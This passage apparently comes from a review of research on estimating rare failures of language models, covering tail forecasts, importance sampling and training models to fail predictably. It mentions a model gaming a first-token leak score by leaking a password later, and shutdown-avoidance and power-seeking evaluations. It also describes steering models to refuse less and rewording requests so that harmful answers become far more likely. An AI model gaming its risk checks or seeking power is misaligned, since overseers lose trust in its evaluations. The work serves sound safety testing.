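where S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ. To forecast the highest score among n inputs, the analyst sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a. The last step converts that score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test inputs has a failure probability of 0.1%, the tenth riskiest has 0.001%, and the scores in between lie on the same line. The values of −log p for these two inputs are 6.9 and 11.5, a ratio of 0.6. The line implies that −log p for the riskiest input is multiplied by 0.6 each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. It would be about 4.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 inputs and 2.5 for the riskiest of 100,000. These values correspond to failure probabilities of 1.6% and 8.3%, both well above the 0.1% of the riskiest input tested.

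The same line gives the frequency of high-risk inputs, which is the value of S at the threshold. To estimate aggregate risk, the analyst draws n inputs at random, taking failure probabilities from the test for ordinary inputs and from the line for inputs beyond the test's range. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of 1 − p over the n inputs, where p is each input's failure probability.

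### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, which they compared with what happened on up to 90,000 others. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is lognormal.

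Forecasts of worst-input risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal forecasts. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The next table converts the paper's average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Measure | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, lognormal |
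|---|---|---|
| Worst-input risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Frequency of high-risk inputs | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test inputs) | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The lognormal does badly because ordinary inputs determine its shape, even though the forecast depends only on the riskiest ones.

A minority of very large errors can explain why the typical error was a factor of 47 even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test inputs to 22 with 1,000.

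In most of these tests, "failure" meant giving one specific sentence. A single pass through the model can calculate that sentence's probability exactly, but this leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but these failure probabilities were much higher, which made them easier to forecast on a logarithmic scale.

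They also tested 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the test set made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the lognormal. Answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what an agent does with real tools.

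### Why a forecast can miss

The line depends on only ten points. In the example above, raising the riskiest input's failure probability from 0.1% to 0.2% and leaving the other nine unchanged would raise the forecast for 100,000 inputs from 8% to 14%. Jones and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but they suggest adding them and testing whether the assumed tail fits. Zhou's protocol for comparing tails would require that test.

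Sampling adds more noise. If 1,000 inputs each fail 1% of the time and each runs 100 times, the highest observed failure rate will typically be 5% or 6%. Rerunning the top inputs and using only the new results would remove this upward bias. An input that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually show no failures in 100 runs, so it has no usable score.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest scores, which makes forecasts from ten points too high on average. The second comes from curvature. If the tail on the ψ scale is heavier than exponential, the points bend away from the line and the forecast is too low. The third comes from rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. A kind that makes up one input in 10,000 is absent from 90% of tests with 1,000 inputs but will almost certainly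 appear among 100,000. When the test set lacks that kind, the forecast describes only the other inputs.

They tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest score for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, a much worse result than the 34% rate of underestimation in the original tests. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the requests on a topic from the same instructions, while real prompts are more varied and include a larger number of rare kinds.

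In all of these tests, the test and deployment inputs came from the same source. Even with a perfect fit, the forecast could be wrong if users change their requests in response to the model's answers or give an agent new kinds of work.

### Importance sampling for one input

A forecast is only as good as the failure probabilities that go into it, and estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per input. Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a different model, the proposal, which fails more often. The estimate corrects for the change by weighting each failure by how probable that answer is under the original model relative to the proposal:

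estimated p = (1/k) · Σ h(x)·P(x)/Q(x).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the original model and the proposal.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the proposal once in ten. Of 500 answers from the proposal, about 50 are failures. In the ideal case each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated failure rate is (50 × 1/1,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 answers to find as many failures.

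Angell and colleagues build the proposal by changing the original model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can also mix the two models' predictions for each token or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

On requests where the result could be checked against 10,000 ordinary samples, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. This saving is far below the ideal case because real weights are unequal. The same check can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

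Because these estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Harmless-looking changes often moved the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Choosing the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but new samples confirmed the effect. When sampled 100 times per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Finding no failures with one wording is therefore weak evidence that another wording is safe.

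Estimates from 30% of the rewordings also predicted the worst-input risk on the rest well. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

### Rarer events and longer outputs

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that this method needs examples of the failure to build its proposal, and finding them may be as hard as the original problem. They instead train a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, using a signal that doesn't require having seen it. If the weights become too uneven, the training automatically keeps the copy closer to the original model.

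They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These were small models and simple events, chosen because the right answer was known. It is much harder to define and check whether an agent will misuse its access to a server.

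Long answers are a serious obstacle for agents because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differ by only 1% per token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and one answer can dominate the estimate. A proposal may also miss some of the ways a failure can happen. The estimate will then usually be too low but may look stable, so the error can go unnoticed. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, which is a particular concern if the agent has real tools.

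*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) estimates failure probabilities without a proposal model. The method uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted partial answers look risky, and the method gives them 50 of the 100 places. Each of those 50 copies then has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If two of them end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure probability is 0.0016.

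The estimate is right on average even if the method identifies risky answers poorly, but the gain in precision is then lost. The tester can reuse the same samples after changing the definition of failure, whereas samples from a proposal distribution built for the old definition may not be reusable. With an agent, however, copying a partial run would mean copying every file and service the agent has changed. The method also helps little when a failure depends on one unpredictable action near the end of the run.

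All three methods estimate the risk of a single input, so they complement the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which need such estimates for many inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most probable next token.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

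A model could also make its forecasts more accurate by becoming riskier. In one run without protection against this, the forecast error shrank but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a score in training only when the adjustment would lower that score.

In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

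The practical benefit in this experiment is doubtful, though, because both forms of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast of so small a risk hardly matters. In a second experiment, with an agent moving through a grid with traps, the new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new training did better only after a further correction to both forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

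A version that changes the model as little as possible tests the idea better, because much of the risk remains. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in the password game. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which is only about 1.8 in the error itself, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model by generating 8,064 full-length replies from each of the original and trained versions. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. But their first attempts on the WildChat prompts left the models unable to reply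 normally, and they had to change how the training preserved ordinary behaviour.

The method can improve forecasts only for the kinds of input included in training, and no experiment used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Training also requires scores for a whole simulated deployment, so the method saves effort only if the developer later makes many forecasts from small tests.
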